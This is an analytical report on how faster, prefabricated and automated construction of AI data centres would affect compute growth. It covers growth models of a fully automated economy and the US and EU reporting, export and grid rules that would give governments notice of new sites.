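Developers add capacity at the same rate for the first 14 months, because the first faster projects are still under construction. Over the next eight months, they finish both the last of the old projects and the first of the new ones. They add 536 units of capacity in that time instead of 196, which would require 2.7 times as many chips and 2.7 times as much new power. The other limits would probably prevent them from adding this much.

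Even without those limits, 1.7 is somewhat high for the remaining gain. Most builders already buy some equipment preassembled, which accounts for about two of the eight months saved. Saving the other six would multiply capacity by 1.5. The gain also shrinks if growth slows. With a doubling time of two years, saving eight months multiplies capacity by only 1.26.

Computing capacity rises by the same factor as power, because a developer who finishes 1.7 times as many halls in a given month fills them with the chips available that month. Using the seven-month doubling time for compute instead would give 2^(8/7), or 2.2. That is too high, because part of the growth in compute comes from better chips, and faster construction does not make new chips arrive sooner.

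### What fewer labour hours do

If a shortage of workers limits construction, the build rate is the available working hours divided by the hours needed per megawatt. With prefabrication, the same crews can finish about 1.77 times as many megawatts a year.

This is a lasting increase in yearly output, but the growth rate stays higher only if the hours per megawatt keep falling. If the workforce grew by 10% a year and hours per megawatt fell by 20% a year, output would grow by 37.5% a year, compared with 10% if the hours stayed the same.

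Workers, power and chips each set a ceiling on what the industry can open in a year:

yearly additions = min(labour, power, chips).

The table uses invented ceilings, in gigawatts a year, and raises only the labour ceiling by a factor of 1.77.

| Case | Labour ceiling, before and after | Power ceiling | Chip ceiling | Opened before | Opened after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour binds | 10 → 17.7 | 13 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 30% |
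| Labour binds, more power available | 10 → 17.7 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| Power binds | 13 → 23 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Chips bind | 13 → 23 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the labour case, crews could open 77% more capacity, but the power supply limits the increase to 30%. With more power, the chip supply would limit it to 50%. The labour case is most realistic in places such as Texas and Ohio, where SemiAnalysis projects the worst shortages of electricians.

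Where power is the limit, building the hall faster does not add capacity. Machines could still help by building solar farms or substations sooner. If they brought power forward by three months across the industry, and nothing else held capacity back, capacity would rise by a factor of 2^(3/10), or 1.23. Finishing the halls eight months sooner would not add to this, because they would stand unused until the power arrived.

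Where chip supply is the limit, faster building can only bring chips out of storage sooner, so the possible gain depends on how long they wait. If compute sold grows 3.3-fold a year and chips start running three months after sale, removing the whole delay would raise working compute by a factor of 3.3^(3/12), or 1.35. Removing one month would raise it by a factor of 1.10. Construction probably causes only part of the delay, because chipmakers sometimes record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, and installation also takes time. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025.

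Most memory is already under contract, so chips are likely to limit the world's total compute through 2027, even if power or labour delays many individual sites. The gain from faster building over that period is therefore probably closer to 1.1 than to 1.7. A company that has its chips but too few halls to put them in could gain much more.

The chip ceiling can rise over time, because TSMC plans its fabs around what its customers expect to need. If developers could reliably finish halls sooner, they could order more chips, and chipmakers would have more reason to invest. Slow construction may already be discouraging that investment. SK Hynix's shares have lost about half their value since their mid-year peak, which Ganglani attributes partly to fears that bottlenecks in data-centre construction will slow AI spending. But even if chipmakers responded immediately, the extra chips would take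 two to five years to arrive.

### Could more compute speed up building?

More compute lets companies train better AI. Better AI could then control robots or design buildings, so that developers finish data centres sooner and add still more compute. If this feedback is strong, the gain from automation would be larger than the estimates above.

Let g be the first gain in compute, and suppose that each 1% of extra compute leads to another r% through faster building. When r is less than 1, the total gain is

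total gain = g^(1/(1 − r)).

With g = 1.74, the total is 1.85 if r = 0.1 and 3.0 if r = 0.5. If r reached 1, each round would add at least as much as the one before, and growth would continue until something else stopped it.

Nobody has measured r, but it is probably small at present. There is good evidence that more compute produces better AI, but much less that better AI shortens construction. The clearest example is design software, which saves about two months. If design were on the critical path everywhere, that saving would multiply capacity by at most 2^(2/10), a one-time gain of 15%. The robots working on sites in 2026 depend little on the largest AI models. The extra compute also requires chips and power to be available.

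Each round of the feedback would also be slow, probably taking at least two years. A modular data centre takes 14 months to build, and companies then have to train a model, develop machines that use it and get contractors to adopt them.

Epoch AI's lead-time argument suggests that faster building would raise the growth rate itself. If investors expand tenfold at a time and wait for each project to open before starting the next, 30-month projects allow growth of 2.5-fold a year (10^(12/30)), and 22-month projects allow 3.5-fold.

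Companies do not seem to wait like this, though. Anthropic's backers lent money for five data centres before construction began, and TSMC is building 20 fabs without waiting for the first few to pay off. Lead times probably matter more when investors are nervous, so shorter build times could increase growth most after a fall in confidence. The feedback would be much stronger if machines could also build the fabs, the power plants and more robots, as they do in models of a fully automated economy.

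## Growth models of a fully automated economy

A company that builds a second factory today also has to find people to work in it. Under full automation, where machines can do every task people now do, the company could manufacture the workers too. Output would then grow as fast as machines could make more machines, including the chip factories and power plants that faster data-centre construction alone would not speed up. Two recent estimates of how long such an economy would take to double are roughly a year.

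### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which an AI system coordinates the project and advises workers who wear cameras and microphones. The second is fully autonomous robot factories, where robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. The third is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

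AI-directed labour needs no new robots, so it could come sooner than the other stages. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× |
| More manual workers | about 2× |
| Combined | about 10× |

The factors multiply to 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds down. It cites studies in which a firm's best workers each produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. The extra manual workers would be office staff whose jobs AI had taken. A summary of the paper adds that the whole gain could come within a few years.

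A tenfold increase in output is probably too high an estimate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses official data in which plants at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, so better management would raise output by around 14% rather than threefold. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* also doubts that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. With a 14% gain from management, 20% more manual workers and the full doubling from better individual work, output would be 2.7 times as high, or less if materials or machines ran short.

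Even a smaller gain would help on building sites, where an inexperienced worker with good instructions could do much of the wiring that now waits for an electrician, except on live circuits.

### How fast robots could double

The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar argue from two estimates that a fully automated robot industry could double in about a year, using today's machinery and cheap AI to run it.

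One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note mistakenly writes "bn"). At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already has. The note predicts that the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh the cost of robots and the time needed to build factories. Better management by AI might then cut the two years to roughly six months to a year.

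The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. A robot that works three times the hours of a labourer paid $40,000 a year, and is twice as productive per hour, does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the new factories needed to build more robots raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

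The paper's one-year doubling time is at the fast end of its own evidence and not entirely consistent with its appendix, which ends by saying that doubling would take "a few years". The paper also notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the number of robots takes 12 months to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so the number of robots would rise 512-fold in just over five years. At a constant 12 months per doubling, the same increase would take nine years.

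They think nanotechnology could eventually cut the doubling time to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But animal populations are weak evidence of how fast machines could reproduce a whole industrial economy.

### Binder's input-output model

Binder replaces these rough ratios with data on 398 American industries. The two projects are not fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory comparison, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

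The data come from input-output tables, which the US government compiles by asking businesses what they buy and from whom. For each dollar of aluminium, the tables record how much the smelter spent on electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The most recent detailed set covers 2017. Binder's calculation has four steps:

1. For each industry, work out three amounts per dollar of yearly output: the inputs it uses up, the capital it needs, and the capital that wears out each year.
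2. Replace the workers with robots and computing. A $30,000 robot body working almost non-stop replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI chips, costing $425,000 with its share of the data centre, replaces the thinking of about 130.
3. Set household consumption and exports to zero, so that all output goes back into production.
4. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest when they all grow at the same rate.

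In symbols, the mix has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of each industry's output, A holds the inputs used up, D the replacement of worn-out capital and B the capital needed, all per dollar of output. The growth rate is g. The equation requires every industry to make just enough for the others' supplies, repairs and expansion. Its solution gives the maximum reinvestment growth rate, which economists also call the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician who worked out the method.

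Suppose, for example, that an economy produces a single good. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 46 cents of inputs and needs 60 cents of capital, of which 6 cents wears out each year. That leaves 48 cents to add to the capital, so the growth rate g is 48/60, or 0.8 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69/g years, or about ten months here.

Binder's results for the full model depend on how many hours factories run. "Emergency" means staffing every plant around the clock, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance. "Continuous" means running all 168 hours of the week, a theoretical maximum. Each row adds to the one before it.

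| Growth rate per year | Current operation | Emergency | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| *Doubling time at this point* | *1.5 years* | *1.2 years* | *9 months* |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
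| *Doubling time at this point* | *3.0 years* | *2.2 years* | *1.2 years* |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the emergency and continuous cases. The usual summary, that output would double about once a year, assumes that nobody consumes anything. It also refers to physical output, which Binder does not convert into gross domestic product (GDP) because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

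These rates are far above today's mainly because so little output now goes into expansion. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Little goes into expansion because new factories are of little use without workers to staff them.

The result does not depend much on using American data. In a coarser version with free labour and current operation, growth ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. Binder excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom from this range because of problems with their figures.

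The fastest-growing mix of industries looks very different from the American economy.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Construction becomes the largest of these industries, at about a fifth of output. If an economy automated its factories but still needed people to put up buildings, it could not keep growing this fast, because its construction workforce would also have to double every year.

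### What construction lags cost

New capital produces nothing while it is on a truck or half built. The single-good economy can show what this costs. It makes 54 cents of new capital a year for every 60 cents it has, a ratio of 0.9, and a tenth of its capital wears out. If each new unit takes L years to enter use, the capital that starts work today was made L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Growth then has to satisfy

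g + d = a·e^(−gL)

with a = 0.9 and d = 0.1.

| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.58 | 14 months |
| 12 months | 0.47 | 18 months |
| 24 months | 0.35 | 24 months |

The first six months of lag reduce growth by about 0.22 and the next six by only 0.11, because additional lag reduces growth less when the economy is already growing more slowly.

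Binder's full model gives similar numbers. The table shows growth rates at emergency operation, which account for the cost of robots and computing but not the extra mining and fuel costs.

| Equipment lag | No lag for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
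| 0.50 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Each lag in this table is about half the construction time, because builders buy materials throughout a project, some of them shortly before it is finished. Binder's main result uses a lag of six months for structures, which corresponds to a one-year build, and one month for equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build today, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Even with a two-year lag, which corresponds to a four-year build, the economy would double about every year and a half.

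For a data hall, full prefabrication would cut the lag from about 11 months to seven. If every kind of capital became available that much sooner, growth in the single-good economy would rise from 0.48 to 0.55 a year, and the doubling time would fall from 17 months to 15. After ten years, the economy would be twice as large as it would have been without faster building. Under full automation, faster building raises the growth rate rather than giving a one-off gain, because each machine can start making other machines sooner.

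Lags reduce growth more when capital is more productive. Doubling *a*, the amount of new capital that each unit of capital makes, raises growth from 0.80 to 1.70 if there is no lag, but only from 0.47 to 0.75 if the lag is a year. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that redesigning production for cheap robots, for example by removing offices and using lighter, shorter-lived machines, would give a doubling time of four to eight months. At that pace, construction time would be one of the main limits on growth.

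### The first doubling takes longer

The maximum rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Binder models the transition from the present American economy using 71 broader industries. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

Electricity generation grows slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital per unit of output. Machinery and metals start from a much lower base relative to what rapid growth requires, so they can double within months. In the model, electricity generation takes 2.4 years to double even with every plant running around the clock and no construction lags. Realistic lags bring that back up to about four years.

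Construction would get harder at the start of the boom. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, and physical goods to become more expensive for a time. A data-centre developer could find electricians scarcer in the first year or two of full automation than before, until there were enough robots to do the work.

The transition model also has a planner who puts every dollar where it adds most to long-run growth. Private investors would be more cautious because, as in the model of the Texas electricity market, each new plant lowers the price all the others receive. Four years is therefore probably optimistic for an ordinary market, though a government could act more like Binder's planner, especially in an arms race.

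### Robots, energy and reinvestment

The models assume robots that can do all the physical work in heavy industry, but the robots on building sites in 2026 mostly repeat one task. Binder argues that the missing part is control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have long used remote-controlled machines for skilled jobs such as surgery and handling radioactive material. An AI system that could do every kind of remote work would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to run such machines. This is a reasonable case that capable robots would follow capable AI, but it gives little idea of how many years it would take to make them reliable at tasks such as terminating cable.

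The price of robots and computing matters much less. If both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time at emergency operation rises from 0.88 years to 1.5, before lags and mining costs. The computing cost is the more uncertain of the two because it rests on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. The true cost could therefore differ from Binder's assumption by much more than a factor of ten. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that a thousandfold higher computing cost could slow growth a lot, but expects any such slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

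Metals are not a serious obstacle, because mining is a small part of the economy. Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Binder's main result allows for this by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. A separate calculation for a grid run on solar panels with four hours of batteries gives only 0.45. Binder conceded to a commenter that four hours of storage would not power the grid through the night. In the later article, Binder puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one. For any country that intends to limit its emissions, this is a better central estimate than 1.2 years.

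Full reinvestment is the least realistic assumption, because people want to consume some of what the machines make. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Countries and companies might reinvest more than that to avoid falling behind. If one country reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, while an equally large rival grows at half that rate, the first will produce about twice as much as the second within two years. One commenter on the series asked who would buy the output, and others replied that rival powers could spend any amount on weapons or grand projects. Those replies show that very high reinvestment is possible, but not that it is likely in peacetime.

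### Law and consent

The models treat permits as a delay, if they include them at all. Binder's faster estimates, with doubling times of four to eight months, assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays. Even where delays remain, they have a limited effect, because a developer can apply for permits before buying materials and, if growth is steady, can apply earlier for a larger project.

A cap on approvals would be much more damaging. If output doubles every year, a county that approves one data centre this year would have to approve 32 five years later. If its council approved no more than two a year, the number of data centres there would grow only linearly, however fast the robots worked. Some countries have paused new grid connections even at today's much slower growth.

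Binder expects such limits to fail because if one American state bans the robots, construction will move to the next, and if the United States refuses them, China will gain a much larger industrial base. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces a podcast interview with Binder, also lists competition as a reason restraint would be unstable. The argument is fairly strong for factories, which can be built almost anywhere. It is weaker if the few countries that control advanced chips and the machines for making them agree on a limit, because a permissive country would then have sites but lack the equipment.

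One reader, introducing a repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the input-output tables measure what industry could do if its owners and governments wanted the fastest possible growth.

### Chip factories

The tables treat semiconductors as an ordinary industry. They describe American factories in 2017, while most advanced AI chips now come from Taiwan, where TSMC prints them using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. The model also assumes a closed economy, so it cannot represent a foreign supplier that is unable to expand.

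In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a sector with long lead times can compensate by expanding more, but admitted not having investigated the question in detail.

A new fab takes about four years to reach full output. To expand more, a chipmaker in an economy growing at 0.59 a year would have to start building now for a market more than ten times as large as today's, and no customer has ever committed to growth like that.

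An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States gives a much lower estimate in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that AGI, even combined with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to only about 17 or 18% over the next two to three years. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of 5.3.

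Robots add little to this estimate because advanced fabs are already automated apart from maintenance and repair. The main obstacles are the supply of equipment and the time it takes to find faults in new manufacturing processes. ASML's lithography machines cost about $300 million each, and its suppliers would have to expand before it could make many more. A wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a small change in one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to run real wafers to find such faults, which has historically taken one to two years for each new generation of chips.

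The engineer calls the 20–30% improvement in the growth rate a guess, and it deserves less weight than the reasons behind it. It also covers only the first few years, starting from existing factories, whereas Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow once it had been reorganised for growth. Both could be right if AI chips hold back the first two or three doublings but matter less once machines have built more factories like ASML's. Those first doublings matter most for AI compute in the years just after full automation.

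### The economists' case for slow growth

Most economists expect growth far slower than annual doubling. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and others, surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% growth a year. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). At that rate, GDP would double about every 20 years.

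The best-developed reason for such caution is the theory of weak links. Production involves many tasks that depend on one another, so output is limited by whichever tasks improve most slowly. If people still do a share h of the work and machines do the rest s times faster, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If people still do 5% of the work, machines that are ten times faster raise output 6.9-fold, and infinitely fast machines raise it 20-fold. The same arithmetic limits how much floor-drilling robots can shorten a data hall's build time.

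Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this theory to American history. They find that machines have improved much faster than people, but that better machines helped mainly by taking over new tasks. They calculate that 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. They assume that the tasks automated next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports the resulting forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti's paper is a draft, and they warn that the numbers will change.

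Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would not stop growth for long, because people freed from all other work could do them. If one task in 20 still needs a person, output can grow 20-fold before workers run short. With a doubling time of 1.2 years, that growth would take about five years, by which time machines could probably do the last tasks too. The weak-links formula gives the same 20-fold limit, but the two sides disagree about how soon machines will take over the final 5% of tasks.

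Other common objections have less force against this model. Economists often argue that growth at the frontier depends on new ideas, which are getting harder to find, but Binder's calculation uses only 2017 technology. They also point out that services such as childcare will remain slow and become relatively expensive, which would hold down GDP growth but wouldn't prevent steel or server production from doubling. New technology also spreads slowly, and Binder accepts that this could delay the process by a few years.

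Much of the dispute is therefore about whether full automation will happen. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, machines can do many tasks but not all, so a forecast of 3.5% does not contradict Binder's result. The weak-links argument is more relevant to data centres over the next several years, when machines will be able to do only some of the work. Binder's reply also applies only to labour shortages, because former office workers can join pipes or carry cable but cannot supply a missing permit or a lithography machine.

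### What the models imply for compute

AI compute is already growing faster than the automated economy in Binder's model. It doubles about every seven months, while physical output in the model doubles every 9 to 14 months. The model leaves out improvements in chips, so a closer comparison is the electrical power of the largest AI site, which has doubled every ten months. Full automation would therefore not necessarily speed up the growth of compute at first, but it would allow rapid growth to continue after the industry had run out of electricians, spare electricity and willing lenders.

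Compute can outgrow the rest of the economy only while its share of resources is rising. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up 0.5% of output because that is all the robots need. Their owners might want much more computing for research or for sale. Raising the share tenfold, to 5%, would add 3.3 doublings of compute on top of general growth. After that, compute would grow only as fast as the economy and its chips allowed.

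Electricity would probably set a limit sooner. The AI chips delivered by January 2026 needed a little over 10 GW. If that demand doubled every ten months for four years, it would reach about 280 GW, more than a third of current peak demand on the American grid. In Binder's transition model, total electricity generation only doubles in those four years, and the robot factories need much of the increase. Solar panels supplying 280 GW would take up about 28,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Belgium.

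None of the models predicts when full automation will arrive. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work well before physical work, because companies have far more data on office work and there are fewer practical obstacles to automating it. In the years between, AI could design data centres, direct crews and manage orders while people still wired the halls.

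## Reporting and licensing rules tested against faster building

Governments learn about new AI data centres largely through rules made for other purposes, such as keeping the grid stable or keeping advanced chips out of China. If builders could finish a hall in six months instead of 21, governments would get much less warning from some of these rules and the same amount from others.

A conventional build typically takes 21 months. A six-month build would be much faster than SemiAnalysis estimates for modular building, although xAI opened Colossus 1 in even less time by converting an old factory.

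### Rules about AI itself

The United States came closest to requiring reports on AI data centres in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have applied to any American company acquiring, developing or coming to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations a second and machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. It would also have applied to companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

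An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Servers for that many chips draw 130 MW. The proposal did not specify a precision, and in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, about 50,000 chips would be enough.

Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter, listing any activity above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have given them 30 days to answer questions about their training plans and security, who held the finished models, and how those models had performed in safety tests. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

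The proposal was meant to carry out an October 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had adopted the rule, and the rule is not in force.

The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold in force, but it applies to training. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The Commission then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the company has to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission doesn't necessarily learn about the data centre from this notification.

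A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, running at 40% of that peak, would pass the European threshold in three days. Colossus 2, which is nearly 15 times as large, would pass it in about five hours. A company could therefore finish training before its notice was due, although developers usually plan such large runs well ahead.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The bans depend on what an AI system can do, so they would apply regardless of how quickly its data centre was built. Build time would matter more for enforcing the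 pause, because a company that defied it could have new capacity running within six months.

### Rules about trade

Companies that BIS approves in advance as "validated end users" can receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS's January 2025 *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* include a universal version of this status for companies operating in many countries. A company with universal status had to give BIS 60 days' notice before building or installing a data centre in a country it had not named in an earlier notice. BIS could respond by requiring licences or adding conditions. A second site in the same country needed no notice. Every February and August, approved companies also had to report how many advanced chips they had at each facility.

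These duties have probably had no practical effect, because they were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The text was still in the regulations in August 2026, but BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An older requirement stayed in force throughout, and in guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences when sending advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

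The November rule extends these controls to companies that use the chips over a network. BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring the limits on remote access into line with those on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies from the restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

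The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Servers with that many chips would draw about 1 MW. Almost any AI data hall is larger than that, so in practice the duty depends on who the customers are. The rule adds together capacity at linked sites, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

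The duty can also begin long after construction. If a foreign data centre later takes on a Chinese customer, chips already installed there can come under the licence requirement, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

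BIS can learn from this process who is renting American chips abroad and who owns those customers, but not what safety tests anyone has run. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

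Suppliers need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the shipment. Malaysia itself plans to require data centres to report their chip imports and power use.

### Rules about energy

Grid regulators want information about data centres because many of them can disconnect at once. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) reports that data centres served by the utility Dominion cut their demand by about 3.8 GW on 22 July 2026, after a fault that the grid's equipment had cleared normally. Six days earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC, the grid reliability body, to file standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), cited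 NERC's warning that these loads are much larger than earlier ones and that developers build them more quickly.

In August, NERC (2026) asked for comments on a revised plan to register the owners and operators of computing sites that have a connected load of at least 50 MW and take power at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more. Its April draft had set the thresholds at 20 MW and 60 kV. Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, explains the choice of 50 MW with an estimate that American data centres will have 79.5 GW of load by the end of 2027. A 50 MW threshold would cover 86% of that load, and a 75 MW threshold, which Texas uses for its own rules on large loads, would cover 80%.

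The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman expected approval in the first quarter of 2027, so the rules are not yet in force.

Under the August draft, grid planners would study each new computing load before it connects. The owner would tell them how much computing equipment the site has, what the equipment is expected to do and how the site would react to a fault. Owners would update this information at least every 13 months, and sooner after a significant change. Planners might be able to tell from the expected use whether a site will train models, since training makes power demand swing sharply. They would not learn which model a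 company was training or whether that model was safe.

The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. The requirement comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a regulation that the Commission adopted in 2024. The reports go into a European database and include energy and water use, floor area and waste heat.

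The table converts the thresholds to H100-equivalents where possible. For the two energy rules, it uses the mid-2026 ratio at Colossus 2, about 1,160 H100-equivalents per MW of IT capacity. The conversion of NERC's 50 MW threshold also allows for cooling and losses.

| Rule | Purpose | Trigger | H100-equivalents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reports | National defence and AI safety | 10^20 operations a second | About 100,000 | Never adopted |
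| EU AI Act | AI safety | 10^25 operations in training | – | In force |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI safety | Traits of an AI system | – | Bill in Congress |
| US 60-day notice | Trade | Planned site in a new country | Any number | Never enforced, probably repealed |
| US remote-access licences | Trade | 12 million units of processing performance for restricted customers | About 750 | In force |
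| NERC registration | Grid reliability | 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more | 41,000–48,000 | Awaiting FERC approval |
| EU energy reports | Energy efficiency | 500 kW of computing equipment | About 580 | In force |

No rule in force requires that an agency responsible for AI safety be told about a new American data centre before it opens. The 2024 proposal would have come closest, because it would have collected information on clusters and safety tests together.

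### When notice would arrive

Faster building reduces the warning a rule gives if its deadline is tied to the start of construction, because less time passes before the site opens, but it makes no difference if the deadline is tied to the opening.

The 2024 proposal could be read in two ways, because it covered both "developing" a cluster and coming to possess one. If developing a cluster includes constructing its building, the first notice would be due three to six months before groundbreaking, depending on where the project falls between quarterly deadlines. If the duty begins only when the company has the finished cluster, notice would be due three to six months before the opening.

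| Rule | Notice in a 21-month build | Notice in a 6-month build | Warning before opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day notice | 2 months before groundbreaking | 2 months before groundbreaking | Falls from 23 months to 8 |
| 2024 proposal, from start of construction | 3–6 months before groundbreaking | 3–6 months before groundbreaking | Falls from 24–27 months to 9–12 |
| 2024 proposal, from possession | 15–18 months after groundbreaking | 0–3 months after groundbreaking | Stays at 3–6 months |
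| Grid study lasting 12 months | 9 months after groundbreaking | 6 months before groundbreaking | Stays at 12 months |
| EU energy report | 26–38 months after groundbreaking | 11–23 months after groundbreaking | None |

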